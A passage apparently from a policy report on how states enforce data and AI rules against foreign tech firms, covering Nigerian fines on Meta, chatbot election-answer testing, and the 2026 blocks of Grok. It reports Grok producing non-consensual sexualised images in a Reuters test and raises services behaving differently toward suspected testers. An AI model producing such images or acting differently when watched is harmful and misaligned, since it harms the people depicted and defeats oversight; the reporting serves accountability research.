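Plants in the emissions market emitted 20–30% less than the others. Greenstone and colleagues found that plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99% of the time, while ThePrint reports 66% compliance under the ordinary rules. These figures measure different things, because plants in the market could comply by buying permits, while the others had to meet a fixed limit. The fall in emissions is the firmer result. Plants in the market also cut pollution at about 11% lower cost.

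The comparison plants had meters too, so the experiment measures the effect of attaching a price to the readings, not the effect of meters alone. About a third of the comparison plants, which were under the ordinary rules, broke those rules despite the meters.

Greenstone and colleagues estimate that extending the market to all 906 plants in Surat that burn coal and other solid fuels would bring benefits at least 25 times its costs. Other Indian states may find the market hard to copy because, as Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) points out, their pollution boards are weak. Automatic measurement reduces the need for honest inspectors, but somebody still has to maintain the meters, notice when one has been blocked and collect the money.

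### What carries over to AI

The EU's system for assessing high-risk AI has the same conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the provider chooses and pays one. Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so they face even less scrutiny than the Gujarat plants, which had to hire an outside auditor under the old rules.

A government could copy the Gujarat reform by collecting a fee from each provider, choosing the assessor itself and paying a university to repeat a share of the tests. Repeat tests would be easier to compare than they are for factories. Smoke changes from hour to hour, so two honest readings can differ, but a second tester can run the same test on a saved copy of the software and expect nearly the same result. Assigning assessors at random would be harder, since a country might have only one laboratory able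 to test medical imaging software.

The accuracy bonus depended on having two numbers to compare. Some duties under AI law can be checked this way. For the credit-scoring tool, one assessor can report the approval rate for each group of applicants, and a second can check it. But high-risk systems must also have suitable human oversight and adequate documentation. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether a system meets either requirement, so a second assessment would not show whether the first assessor had lied or had just been generous.

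It is often harder to measure the harm an AI system does than to check whether a company has met its duties. No instrument records how many students a grading system marked unfairly, or how many lonely people a chatbot persuaded to spend money they could not afford. The closest equivalent to a pollution meter on a chimney is the automatic log that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep. But the companies involved hold the log, and it records what the system did without showing whether that was right.

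A regulator with few inspectors could probably monitor lending. It could require all lenders to send monthly counts of applications and approvals by district, and one analyst with a spreadsheet could then see which lenders refuse applicants in one district twice as often as elsewhere. The gap would not prove discrimination, because applicants' incomes and debts also differ, and a lender might falsify its counts. But officers could use the gaps to decide which lenders' files to open first, and they could check a random sample of the counts against the lenders' own records. Hiring platforms could report in a similar way, but there is no obvious figure to request for chatbots.

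### Testing a service from outside

Anyone can test a public chatbot, even with no legal power over the company that runs it. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to put voters' questions to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions came word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October the testers had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

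*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner 2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

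The testers also asked some questions in Spanish. For voting questions, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A small regulator could repeat this part of the test in its national language with a few subscriptions and some staff time. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to run that check themselves.

A company that does badly in such a test can usually object that the testers did not see what its customers see, because a service can behave differently depending on the account, settings and country. For example, safeguards on a public website may be inactive when testers use the developer interface.

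The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) examined ChatGPT and Google's AI using different types of account and session, a sensible precaution. A dishonest company could treat suspected testers differently from other users. Volkswagen did this for years with diesel cars whose software switched on the full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. A regulator that tests chatbots should therefore use ordinary accounts and not announce itself.

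Outside testers also need to know the right answer. A wrong voting deadline is easy to spot because election offices publish the dates, but a fake poll is harder to catch. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data, and Innovating for the Public Good's *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) found the firm's work in AI answers about 15 races. Until investigators examined the firm's raw data, a tester who compared those answers with the published polls would have marked them correct.

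Outside testers cannot detect some violations, however skilled they are. They cannot see a model's training data. If a chatbot recites someone's medical record, the record was probably in that data, but the company may have used the record unlawfully even if the chatbot never recites it. They also cannot query a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

For a risk-based law, the most serious gap in outside testing is decisions about individuals, since hiring, credit and exam scoring are high-risk because they involve such decisions. The credit-scoring tool has no public page where a tester can type a question. A researcher could send lenders pairs of applications that differ only in the address, but false loan applications may be a crime, and each pair yields only one comparison. The lender holds thousands of real decisions, but the authority needs legal power to obtain them. It is far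 more likely to have that power over a local lender than over the foreign company that built the tool.

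## Making a foreign company pay or change its conduct

A regulator that has proved a violation still has to issue an order that survives in court, and then get the company to obey it. Nigeria has an unusually full record of trying this against a large foreign company. Between July 2024 and February 2025, three of its agencies imposed fines totalling about US$290 million on Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, or on its Nigerian subsidiary. A settlement later cancelled one fine and a court struck down another. Meta was still negotiating over the third in September 2026.

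### A US$32.8 million order and what replaced it

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry into Meta on 20 September 2023, three months after the president signed the law that the commission enforces. A Nigerian non-profit had complained that Meta used behavioural advertising, which chooses ads by tracking what each person does online, without users' explicit consent. According to allAfrica's *$32.8 Million Fine Dispute* (2025), the commission also alleged that Meta processed data about people who had no account, sent Nigerians' data abroad without permission, targeted minors and failed to file a compulsory audit.

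After 17 months of letters and meetings with Meta, the commission issued its Final Orders on 18 February 2025. It counted more than 60 million affected Nigerians and demanded a "remedial fee" of $32.8 million, about 55 cents each. It also gave Meta eight directives on changing its conduct.

Meta challenged the orders in the Federal High Court in Abuja. On 4 March Judge James Omotosho let the case go ahead but refused to suspend the orders in the meantime. Meta argued that the commission had denied it a fair hearing, and the commission replied that Meta had not followed the rules for bringing the case. The judge was due to rule on these preliminary points on 3 October, but that day both sides told him they wanted to settle. They signed an agreement on 30 October, and he entered it as the court's judgment on 3 November, although no judge had considered whether Meta broke the law.

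Neither side published the terms. The newspaper Premium Times later obtained certified copies and compared them with the original orders in a report that allAfrica republished as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026).

| Subject | Orders, February 2025 | Settlement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $32.8 million | None, but Meta pays the commission's lawyers |
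| Behavioural advertising | Get express, specific consent immediately | Rely on an "appropriate lawful basis" |
| Impact assessment | Assess what the algorithms do to human rights and democracy in Nigeria | Take account of the Act's rules on assessments |
| Data sent abroad | Stop unless the commission approves | Have "safeguards" |
| Data on non-users | Stop collecting it from users | No specific term |
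| Privacy policy | Add expert opinion on the risks of profiling | No specific term |
| Public education | Link to videos on the dangers of data misuse | Dropped |
| Equal treatment | Give Nigerians opportunities similar to those in the EU and US | Dropped |

Under the settlement, Meta must use its "best endeavours" to keep improving its data protection measures. Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse, a data protection lawyer whom Premium Times interviewed, points out that the Act already required the other things Meta promised. The new wording is also much harder to enforce, because it is hard to say what would breach a duty to use best endeavours, whereas one behavioural ad shown without consent would have breached the original orders.

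Several outlets reported a different outcome. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, wrote that Meta was paying the $32.8 million, although the same article described the clause that releases Meta from debts. Arise News (2025) presented the sum as an agreed settlement while the talks were still going on. The African Mirror wrote that Meta would have to obtain explicit consent before targeting ads. In *META and NDPC'S Consent Judgment*, the lawyer Olumide Babalola explains that he read the certified copy and found no payment in it. He has since taken Meta to court on behalf of users, so he is not neutral, but Premium Times reads the text the same way. A researcher who counted enforcement from headlines would record this case as a $32.8 million success.

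The commission also gave up the right to start new proceedings or issue new orders about the matters in dispute, though it can still act on other violations. It is unclear whether it could act if Meta continued the same practice, since Meta could argue that the matter is settled and the commission could argue that each day's processing is a new breach.

### The commission's case for settling

Itunu Dosekun, the commission's spokesman, told Premium Times that the commission wants companies to correct their breaches as well as pay fines, and that it has to balance privacy against economic growth. He said Meta was complying and had published privacy-awareness material with the commission on Meta's platforms. The commission has also launched a scheme called Meta-Supported Initiatives for Data Protection, according to Telecompaper's *Nigerian Data Protection Commission starts scheme to check Meta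 privacy safeguarding*.

A better argument for settling is that the commission might have lost. In June 2026 a Nigerian court threw out another agency's fine partly because the agency had not given the company a fair hearing, and Meta was accusing the data commission of the same thing. But the data commission's position looks stronger. It had corresponded with Meta and met its representatives many times, and a tribunal had rejected a similar complaint from Meta in April 2025. Even if the commission feared losing, it could have dropped the fine and kept the directives, which would fit the idea of remediation, but it gave up both.

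The commission's incentives may have mattered too. The fee would have gone to the federal government, according to Lawyard's *Data Privacy Lawyers Move to Halt Meta–NDPC Consent Judgment*, so the commission would have had to continue the case for money it couldn't keep. Settling got its lawyers paid and brought it Meta's cooperation. Any authority in that position has a reason to accept a small settlement, even if its officials are honest. Lawyard also reports that an association of privacy lawyers asked the court to suspend the settlement, complaining that it lacked transparency and didn't consider victims' rights.

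Tracy Keshi, who works on technology and governance at a Nigerian journalism centre, says one benefit of the deal is that it shows the commission can get a major platform to negotiate. She also warns that large companies will conclude from it that they can negotiate their way around penalties. Ndatse sees no strong evidence that Meta treats Nigerians' data differently now. He says the privacy controls they have come from a global system that Meta built largely to satisfy stricter regulators such as Europe's.

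### The US$220 million penalty

Nigeria's competition regulator, the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, started investigating Meta and WhatsApp in 2020. It worked with the data commission for 38 months and imposed a $220 million penalty on 19 July 2024. Its main complaints were that the companies took Nigerians' personal data without consent, treated them worse than users elsewhere, and used WhatsApp's dominance to force a privacy policy on them. It also found Meta had not filed its data protection audits for two years, according to JURIST (2024).

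The companies appealed to a specialist tribunal, which ruled nine months after the penalty. According to the commission's official statement (FCCPC, 2025), the tribunal upheld the $220 million, added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation, and set aside only one of the commission's orders. It also held that the commission had given the companies a fair hearing and had the power to deal with privacy.

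The official record confirms the award but does not confirm that Meta paid it. Meta had until the end of June 2025 to pay. Two months later, the commission told reporters it had no update, according to Techpoint Africa's *Meta threatened to exit Nigeria over $220m fine* (2025). Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026), published more than 14 months after the deadline, reported that Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement because its first appeal had failed. A company would be very unlikely to negotiate over a fine it had already paid, so the fine was almost certainly still unpaid in September 2026.

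The human-rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) suggested that the $220 million fine might be a mere "cost of doing business" for Meta. It thought the orders on conduct mattered more, such as the requirement for a screen where users could refuse to share extra data. Outsiders can check payment more easily than conduct, but journalists still had to ask for more than a year before they could check whether Meta had paid.

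### The threat to leave

After losing at the tribunal, Meta warned in its appeal papers that the risk of enforcement might force it to close Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria, Dawn reports. Meta did not mention WhatsApp. According to Nairametrics (2025), the company considered the regulators' demands unrealistic. The competition commission called the threat a calculated attempt to turn the public against it, and said leaving would not cancel Meta's obligations. In the statement *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (Press Council, 2025), digital-rights groups urged the authorities to stand firm. Facebook and Instagram stayed online after the payment deadline passed.

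Leaving Nigeria would have cost Meta its profits there permanently, while the fines were a one-time payment that it could contest. But a company may threaten to leave one country to discourage others from following that country's example, so the threat can be rational even when carrying it out would lose money. Companies sometimes carry out part of such a threat. Since August 2023, Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because a new law would have made it pay publishers, but it has kept the rest of its Canadian business.

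A country with a larger market can impose a larger fine before a company's threat to leave becomes believable. Suppose Meta makes $1 a year in profit from each user (an invented figure). Nigeria's 60 million users would then be worth $60 million a year, and a fine of $32.8 million would be about half a year's profit. For a country with two million users, the same fine would be more than 16 years' profit, and a threat to leave would be believable. That country would have to set a much smaller fine or regulate jointly with its neighbours.

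### Parent or subsidiary

The third Nigerian agency, the Advertising Regulatory Council (ARCON), had trouble finding the right company to punish. In 2022 it sued Meta Platforms Inc., the American parent, for 30 billion naira over ads ARCON had not approved. According to Nairametrics, Meta replied that, because it was a foreign company, Nigerian courts had no power over it unless it chose to submit. ARCON dropped the case in July 2024, and that October it demanded 60 billion naira, about $37 million, from the local subsidiary, Facebook Nigeria Operations Limited.

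The subsidiary answered that it did not own or run Facebook. The Federal High Court in Lagos agreed on 18 June 2026 (Business Hallmark, *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*, 2026). Justice Yellim Bogoro held that the subsidiary was legally separate from Meta and that ARCON had produced no credible evidence that the subsidiary controlled the platforms (Soyele, *Court Declares ARCON’s N60bn Fine Against Facebook Nigeria Illegal*, 2026). The judge also found that ARCON had not heard the company's defence. Because the statute treated unapproved advertising as a crime, only a court could impose the fine.

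These failures need different fixes. The power to fine depends on how the law is drafted, and another Nigerian judge had earlier ruled against ARCON on its power to fine, according to THISDAY's *ARCON vs. Facebook* (2026). An AI law could avoid the problem by making its penalties administrative, where the constitution allows it, and by including a right to a hearing in the procedure. Proving that a subsidiary controls a platform is harder, because the parent holds the evidence. A statute can make that proof unnecessary by holding a local affiliate responsible for the group's compliance, or by requiring the parent to name a local agent.

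allAfrica's *Presidential Aide's Defence of Facebook Judgment Sparks Debate* (2026) reports that in July a presidential aide, who was also vice-president of the national advertisers' association, publicly defended the judgment. His critics said this made the presidency look as if it were siding with Meta against ARCON, a federal agency. Such remarks may reasonably lead a company to expect that the government will not support its own regulator for long.

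Private citizens had more success against the parent company, Meta Platforms Inc. On 25 September 2026 the High Court of Lagos State ruled for five people and a rights organisation who had sued it over behavioural advertising. The case took 254 days from filing to judgment, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). Meta denied having an office at the Lagos address the applicants gave, and it argued that profiling was necessary to fulfil its contract with users. The judge rejected the contract argument and awarded about $100,000, one thousandth of the general damages the applicants had asked for.

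The settlement did not bind users, so their suit could challenge the same practice that the data commission had agreed to stop pursuing. The judge also ordered Meta to file a sworn statement within eight weeks showing that its data processing in Nigeria complies with the law. A weak regulator could copy this order with little effort, because the company has to assemble the proof. Whoever signs a false statement risks prosecution, at least if they come to Nigeria.

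Other private cases against Meta have gone less well. In January a Nigerian court awarded the lawyer Femi Falana $25,000, but Meta has appealed (Techpoint Africa, 2026, *Experts raise concerns over Nigerian court’s $25,000 ruling against Meta*). In September another court dismissed a $25 million claim because the applicant had not provided enough evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). An individual who sues over an AI system will usually face the same difficulty, since the company holds the records.

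### What the Nigerian fines were worth

A firm complies when the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the firm saves by breaking the rule. Two of the three Nigerian fines, worth about $70 million together, have brought the treasury nothing. If Meta settles its $220 million penalty for half, it will pay $110 million, or 38% of the roughly $290 million the agencies announced. If it settles for a quarter, it will pay $55 million, or 19%.

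Whether those sums would deter a company depends on S, the amount it saves by not complying, which outsiders do not know. Suppose that asking for consent would cost Meta 50 cents per user a year in lost advertising, or $30 million across 60 million users. The data commission's case lasted 25 months from the start of the inquiry to the settlement, so Meta would have saved about $63 million by not asking for consent until then. That is nearly twice the $32.8 million fine, so the fine would not have deterred Meta even if payment had been certain.

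The competition penalty is large enough to deter, but the case has been slow. Meta would have saved $180 million over the six years from 2020 to 2026, so the penalty deters only if the chance of paying it is above 82%. Had the case taken two years, Meta would have saved $60 million, and a 27% chance would have been enough. A government that cannot raise its odds of collecting may deter companies better by shortening its cases.

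Unless the penalty accrues interest, a company also saves money by paying late. At an interest rate of 10% a year, paying $220 million two years late saves it about $38 million, more than the data commission's entire fine. Legislators can remove that incentive by charging interest from the date of the first order. They can also require a company to deposit the fine before it appeals, although a foreign company might then say that the country denies it a fair hearing.

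An order to change conduct works differently because S stops growing on the day the company obeys. If Meta had added the consent screen in March 2025, when the judge refused to suspend the orders, it would have lost the $30 million a year from then on, whatever happened to the fine.

### Strong regulators and a company that stayed away

European cases help separate the problems peculiar to Nigeria from those any state would face. Clearview AI, a small American company, has copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial-recognition search engine, which it sells mainly to police. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €96 million for processing Europeans' faces without a legal basis. That includes €5.2 million that France added when the company did not show that it had obeyed its earlier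 order.

Clearview has no office in the European Union, and it told the Dutch authority that it had no customers there either. The privacy organisation noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against the company in Austria in October 2025, says the authorities have found no way to enforce their fines and bans. These regulators had trained lawyers, stable budgets and a law that clearly covered foreign companies. They detected and proved violations and issued orders, but they could not make Clearview comply, and more inspectors would not have helped. The Dutch authority considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable, which would matter only if a director travelled to Europe or owned something there.

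American courts have traditionally refused to collect another country's fines. They are more willing to enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a private person, if the foreign court was fair and had jurisdiction. The modest damages that the Lagos court awarded might therefore be easier to collect in California than the competition commission's $220 million fine.

Clearview did have to compensate people in the United States, its home country, because it could not ignore an American court. People in Illinois and other states sued it under local privacy laws, and in 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a claim on 23% of the company's value, since it had too little cash to pay an ordinary settlement.

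European authorities also had some success acting against Clearview's users. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using the service unlawfully. Under an AI law the police would be the deployer. An authority that can fine deployers can close its market to a provider it cannot enforce its rules against, although photographs of the country's citizens stay in the provider's database.

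Ireland has the advantage that Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and many other large technology companies run their European business from Dublin, which makes its Data Protection Commission the lead regulator for much of the industry. By the end of 2025 the commission had imposed just over €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or half of one per cent. Companies may appeal, and the commission must get a court to confirm a fine before it can collect.

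This differs from the Clearview failure because the companies that owe the Irish fines have offices, staff and billions of euros in revenue inside the EU, so they will have to pay whatever the courts uphold. The delay may last many years and benefits them financially, as the interest calculation shows. But a poor state should expect low early collection rates even if enforcement is working, and should not judge a young authority by those rates alone.

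### Deleted iris scans in Kenya

Worldcoin, since renamed World, scans people's irises with a metal sphere to give each person a digital identity. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, is based in San Francisco. In mid-2023 hundreds of thousands of Kenyans signed up, many of them queuing in Nairobi for cryptocurrency tokens worth about $50. The government suspended the scheme in August 2023, and police raided a warehouse that the company used.

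The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the constitution, took the matter to the High Court. In May 2025 the court ruled that the company had not done a proper data protection impact assessment, and that people offered money had not consented freely. It gave the company seven days to delete the biometric data, supervised by Kenya's data commissioner. The commissioner has since confirmed the deletion.

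Kenya's action against Worldcoin went better than either of Nigeria's cases for three reasons. Worldcoin needed people and machines on Kenyan streets, so the police could stop the collection before any court had ruled. Its queues also made the collection easy to detect. Finally, the court's order was specific enough to check whether the company had obeyed it. Nigeria's original directives were also that specific, but its settlement mostly was not.

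But the company also lost little by obeying, because it had already stopped scanning in Kenya. A commissioner in Nairobi can also check only the storage that a company discloses, and cannot rule out another copy abroad. The equivalent order for AI would be to delete a model trained on unlawful data. A provider would lose far more by obeying that order, and customers in other countries would also be affected, so it would have much more reason to resist.

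### Authorities on paper and in practice

Nigeria and Kenya have some of the more active regulators in Africa. Forty African countries have data protection laws, according to Kimumwe's count from CIPESA, which does not sell compliance services. Probably a little over 30 have a data protection authority, and some of those authorities have barely started work.

Countries can take years to set up an authority after passing a law. Cape Verde passed its first data protection law in 2001, but its authority did not begin work until 2015. Angola passed its law in 2011, and its authority started around 2019. If AI laws follow the same path, a country that passes one in 2026 might not have a working regulator until the mid-2030s.

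Comparable figures on budgets and staff are scarce, which makes these authorities hard to judge. Ireland's commission has more than 200 staff and a budget of nearly €30 million a year, yet it still needs years to finish a case against a large platform. Few African authorities have similar resources. The Nigerian commission spent 17 months on its inquiry into Meta and then had to defend the result in court against the company's senior advocates.

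Regulators also differ in their independence from government. South Africa's Information Regulator answers to parliament, and in 2023 it fined the justice ministry, through which its own budget passes, five million rand. Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office sits inside the government's information technology agency, which makes it awkward for the office to investigate government databases. But in July 2025 it ordered Google to register with it within 30 days, PPC Land reports. An office can be reluctant to confront its own government yet willing to act against foreign companies, or the reverse.

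Babalola calls it a double standard that the Nigerian commission has fined other organisations in the country, which complied, while Meta escaped. The difference may only reflect leverage, since a Nigerian bank cannot threaten to leave Nigeria and its regulator can reach its accounts. The same authority can therefore have a respectable record against local firms and a poor one against foreign firms, a difference that an average of the two would hide.

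### Where leverage comes from

A state can take by force only the assets a company holds locally. Russia fined Google about $100 million in 2021, and bailiffs seized its Russian subsidiary's bank account the following year. The subsidiary then went bankrupt. Google had stopped selling ads in Russia by then, and there was nothing left to seize for further fines, although Google's search engine still worked there.

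Some governments therefore pass local-presence rules, which require foreign companies to keep an office or a legal representative in the country. The EU's data protection law requires many companies without an establishment there to appoint a representative, but a company willing to ignore fines can ignore that duty too. Turkey used a more effective penalty. Its 2020 law required large social networks to appoint a local representative, and the government fined those that refused, then banned Turkish businesses from buying ads on them. The law also threatened to slow their traffic, a step towards network blocking. Facebook and Twitter both agreed to appoint representatives in early 2021.

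The ad ban worked because it applied to Turkish companies, which had to obey Turkish law. It also left the service available to users, so the government could keep the ban in place without much public anger. Such a ban would give less leverage to a country with few advertisers, and it would have little effect on an AI provider that earns its money from subscriptions. Ordering banks and card companies to block subscription payments would be more effective against such a provider.

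Threatening a company's local staff is the most powerful way to make it comply, and also the most dangerous. In 2021 Russian officials threatened to prosecute Google and Apple employees unless the companies removed an opposition voting app from their stores, and the companies removed it. A government that can jail a company's local manager can enforce bad rules as well as good ones, and some companies will stay out of a country rather than put an employee at risk. A rule requiring a representative who can receive documents, hold a deposit and answer questions, without being personally liable for the company's offences, is weaker but easier for a company to accept.

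The EU's AI Act uses a version of this. A provider outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a high-risk system on the market, and the representative keeps the documents authorities may ask to see. The provider of the credit-scoring tool would probably comply to reach a market of 450 million people. In a country with a dozen lenders, it might decide that a representative would cost more than the sales are worth and keep selling online without one.

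The lenders are easier to reach because they hold local licences, keep local accounts and cannot move abroad. If the law forbids them to use a high-risk system whose provider has no representative and no deposit in the country, the provider has to appoint a representative and make a deposit or lose its customers, and the regulator never has to collect anything in California. Borrowers and lenders will suffer if the provider leaves, so the regulator should first find out whether another tool is available.

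## Cutting off a service through networks and licences

Telecom operators depend on the state even more than lenders do. A mobile operator needs a licence and radio spectrum, and it has spent heavily on masts, cables and exchanges that it cannot take abroad. Its regulator can fine it, refuse to renew its licence or send officials to switch off its equipment. Even a government that cannot collect a fine from a company in California can often give orders to the operators that carry the company's traffic.

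### Nigeria's fine on MTN

MTN, a South African company, is Nigeria's largest mobile operator and had about 60 million subscribers there in 2015. The Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecom regulator, required operators to register the owner of every SIM card, partly because kidnappers and the armed group Boko Haram were using anonymous phones. In October 2015 the commission fined MTN 1.04 trillion naira, then about US$5.2 billion, for leaving 5.2 million unregistered cards active after a deadline. The fine was 200,000 naira per card, and the total was roughly a year's revenue from MTN's Nigerian business.

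MTN's chief executive resigned within weeks. The regulator cut the fine to 780 billion naira in December, and MTN sued, arguing that one body could not write the rule, judge the breach and set the penalty. MTN dropped the case two months later and paid 50 billion naira as a sign of good faith. In June 2016 the two sides settled on 330 billion naira over three years, 32% of the original fine. MTN paid the last instalment in May 2019.

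Nigeria cut MTN's fine steeply, but the company paid the full settlement. At the official exchange rate on the day of the settlement, that was about $1.67 billion, nearly six times the fines that three Nigerian agencies later announced against Meta. The naira fell soon afterwards, which made the instalments cheaper in dollars. MTN could hardly threaten to leave, since it would have had to abandon its network and its largest market.

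The effect on registration was more mixed. MTN cut off about 5 million lines in 2015 and another 4.5 million or so early the next year, so the order to disconnect worked. But traders went on selling cards they had registered in other people's names. In December 2020 the government started again and ordered every subscriber to link their SIM card to a national identity number. In April 2022 operators barred more than 70 million unlinked lines from making calls. The licence gave the regulator power over MTN, but in 2015 Nigeria had no identity database covering most of its people, so MTN had little to check a customer's name against.

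### How a network block works

Telecom regulators can use the same power over operators against a foreign website or app, by ordering internet providers to stop their customers reaching it. This is called network blocking, and it works even if the foreign company refuses to comply, as long as local operators carry out the order.

The regulator first needs a legal basis. Indonesia used a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. The Philippine government relied on its Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, which was a shakier basis because the Supreme Court had struck down the clause that let the justice department block online material without a court order in 2014.

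The regulator then sends operators a list of web addresses and a deadline. This is easy in a country with a few large operators. In Brazil, which has many small ones, the regulator had to notify about 20,000 operators.

Most operators start with the cheapest method. A phone finds a website's numerical address in a directory called the domain name system (DNS), and most people use the directory their operator runs, so the operator only has to change one entry. Sinar Project's *Internet Censorship Update* (2026) found from measurements by volunteers that the altered entry in Malaysia sends users to a server the regulator maintains. When the Philippine operator Globe blocked the chatbot Grok, its customers got a browser warning that their connection was not private because the page they reached belonged to Globe, according to BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026).

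Users can get round a directory block in a minute by switching to another company's directory in their phone's settings. Operators can instead refuse all traffic to the site's numerical addresses, but many sites share those addresses. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it cut off millions of addresses belonging to Amazon and Google and disrupted shops and banks, while Telegram kept working. Operators can also inspect the traffic itself for the site's name, but this needs expensive equipment. In most countries, people can get round all three kinds of block with a virtual private network, or VPN, which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a computer abroad.

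### Three blocks of Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and has built it into his social network X. Around the start of 2026, users were asking it to undress people in photographs, including children, and posting the results. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying users, according to Ang (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and was the first country to do so.

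Malaysia followed on 11 January. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports that the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It demanded technical safeguards and effective moderation to prevent content that breaks Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which covers obscene material online. X's replies, on 7 and 9 January, dealt mainly with how users could report images. The commission decided that this did not address the risks in the tool's design and ordered internet providers to block Grok until effective safeguards were in place.

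X announced on 14 January that it would stop Grok from showing people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever such images are illegal, according to SpaceDaily's *Fury over Grok sexualized images despite new restrictions* (2026). The Philippines went ahead with a ban anyway. Its technology ministry asked the telecom regulator on 16 January to block Grok within 24 hours, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026), and users were losing access by that afternoon.

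| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Restored | 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Length | 22 days | 12 days | 5 days |
| What the company promised | Written commitment: stronger technical protection, limits on some features, revised policies, incident response | Confirmation that it had added the required safeguards | No more "content manipulation", and no pornographic content |

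The promise to the Philippines is the most specific. The country's cybercrime centre quoted the company as saying that Grok would no longer use any content manipulation (Lema, 2026, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*). If that is taken literally, a single edited photograph would break the promise. X's letter to Indonesia, described in VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*, lists kinds of measures without specifying which images Grok would refuse to make. This makes a breach harder to show, as with Meta's duty in Nigeria to use its "best endeavours".

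In Malaysia, the minister told parliament on 22 January that X's representatives had confirmed the fixes at a meeting the day before, as The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026) reports. The MCMC lifted the block a day later, subject to monitoring. It had hired solicitors to start legal proceedings but did not explain what these would involve or what the fixes were, according to the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

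Indonesia kept its block on Grok the longest. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) listed it among the countries that had restored access by 26 January, but that night the Indonesian minister told legislators that Grok was still blocked (The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026)). The ministry restored access on 1 February and warned that it would suspend Grok again if it found violations.

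Malaysia went from its first notice to a block in eight days, whereas Nigeria's data commission spent 17 months on its Meta case. Detection in Malaysia was easy because users were posting the images publicly, and the order went to companies that would obey it. The MCMC acted although it had recorded only 17 reports or complaints about Grok by 22 January.

Richer governments took longer. The European Commission opened an investigation into X on 26 January, and two American attorneys general did not sue Musk's companies until 23 November, alleging that they avoided safeguards when they designed the chatbot, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) describes the blocks as a shift by Southeast Asian states from late adopters of AI rules to early movers.

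It is harder to tell how far the blocks changed Grok. X restricted image generation to paying users before any country had blocked it. X imposed a wider restriction after two countries had blocked Grok, but Britain, California and other governments were also pressing the company at the time. The blocks probably led X to write to Indonesia and send representatives to meet Malaysia's minister, but they may explain little about the changes it made worldwide.

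### Testing the promises

In the best test of Grok after X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave it clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and with 29 of 43 on 27–28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, a drop that chance alone could produce about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so such safeguards were clearly feasible.

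Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by the second round. But the result does not show that X broke its promise to them, because the company had promised limits only where such images are illegal, and Grok may have behaved differently for a user in Manila. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity.

Philippine officials said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied, and Indonesia's ministry said it would keep testing. None of the three announcements gave test results. A regulator could have repeated the Reuters test locally every month, published the number of refusals, and based any threat of a second block on the results.

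### Longer suspensions in Brazil and Nigeria

Grok's absence was too short to show much about the drawbacks of a block. Brazil suspended X for 39 days in 2024. Musk had closed the company's Brazilian office during a dispute over court orders to block accounts that the Supreme Court accused of spreading threats and disinformation. On 30 August Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered the suspension after X failed to name a legal representative in the country within 24 hours.

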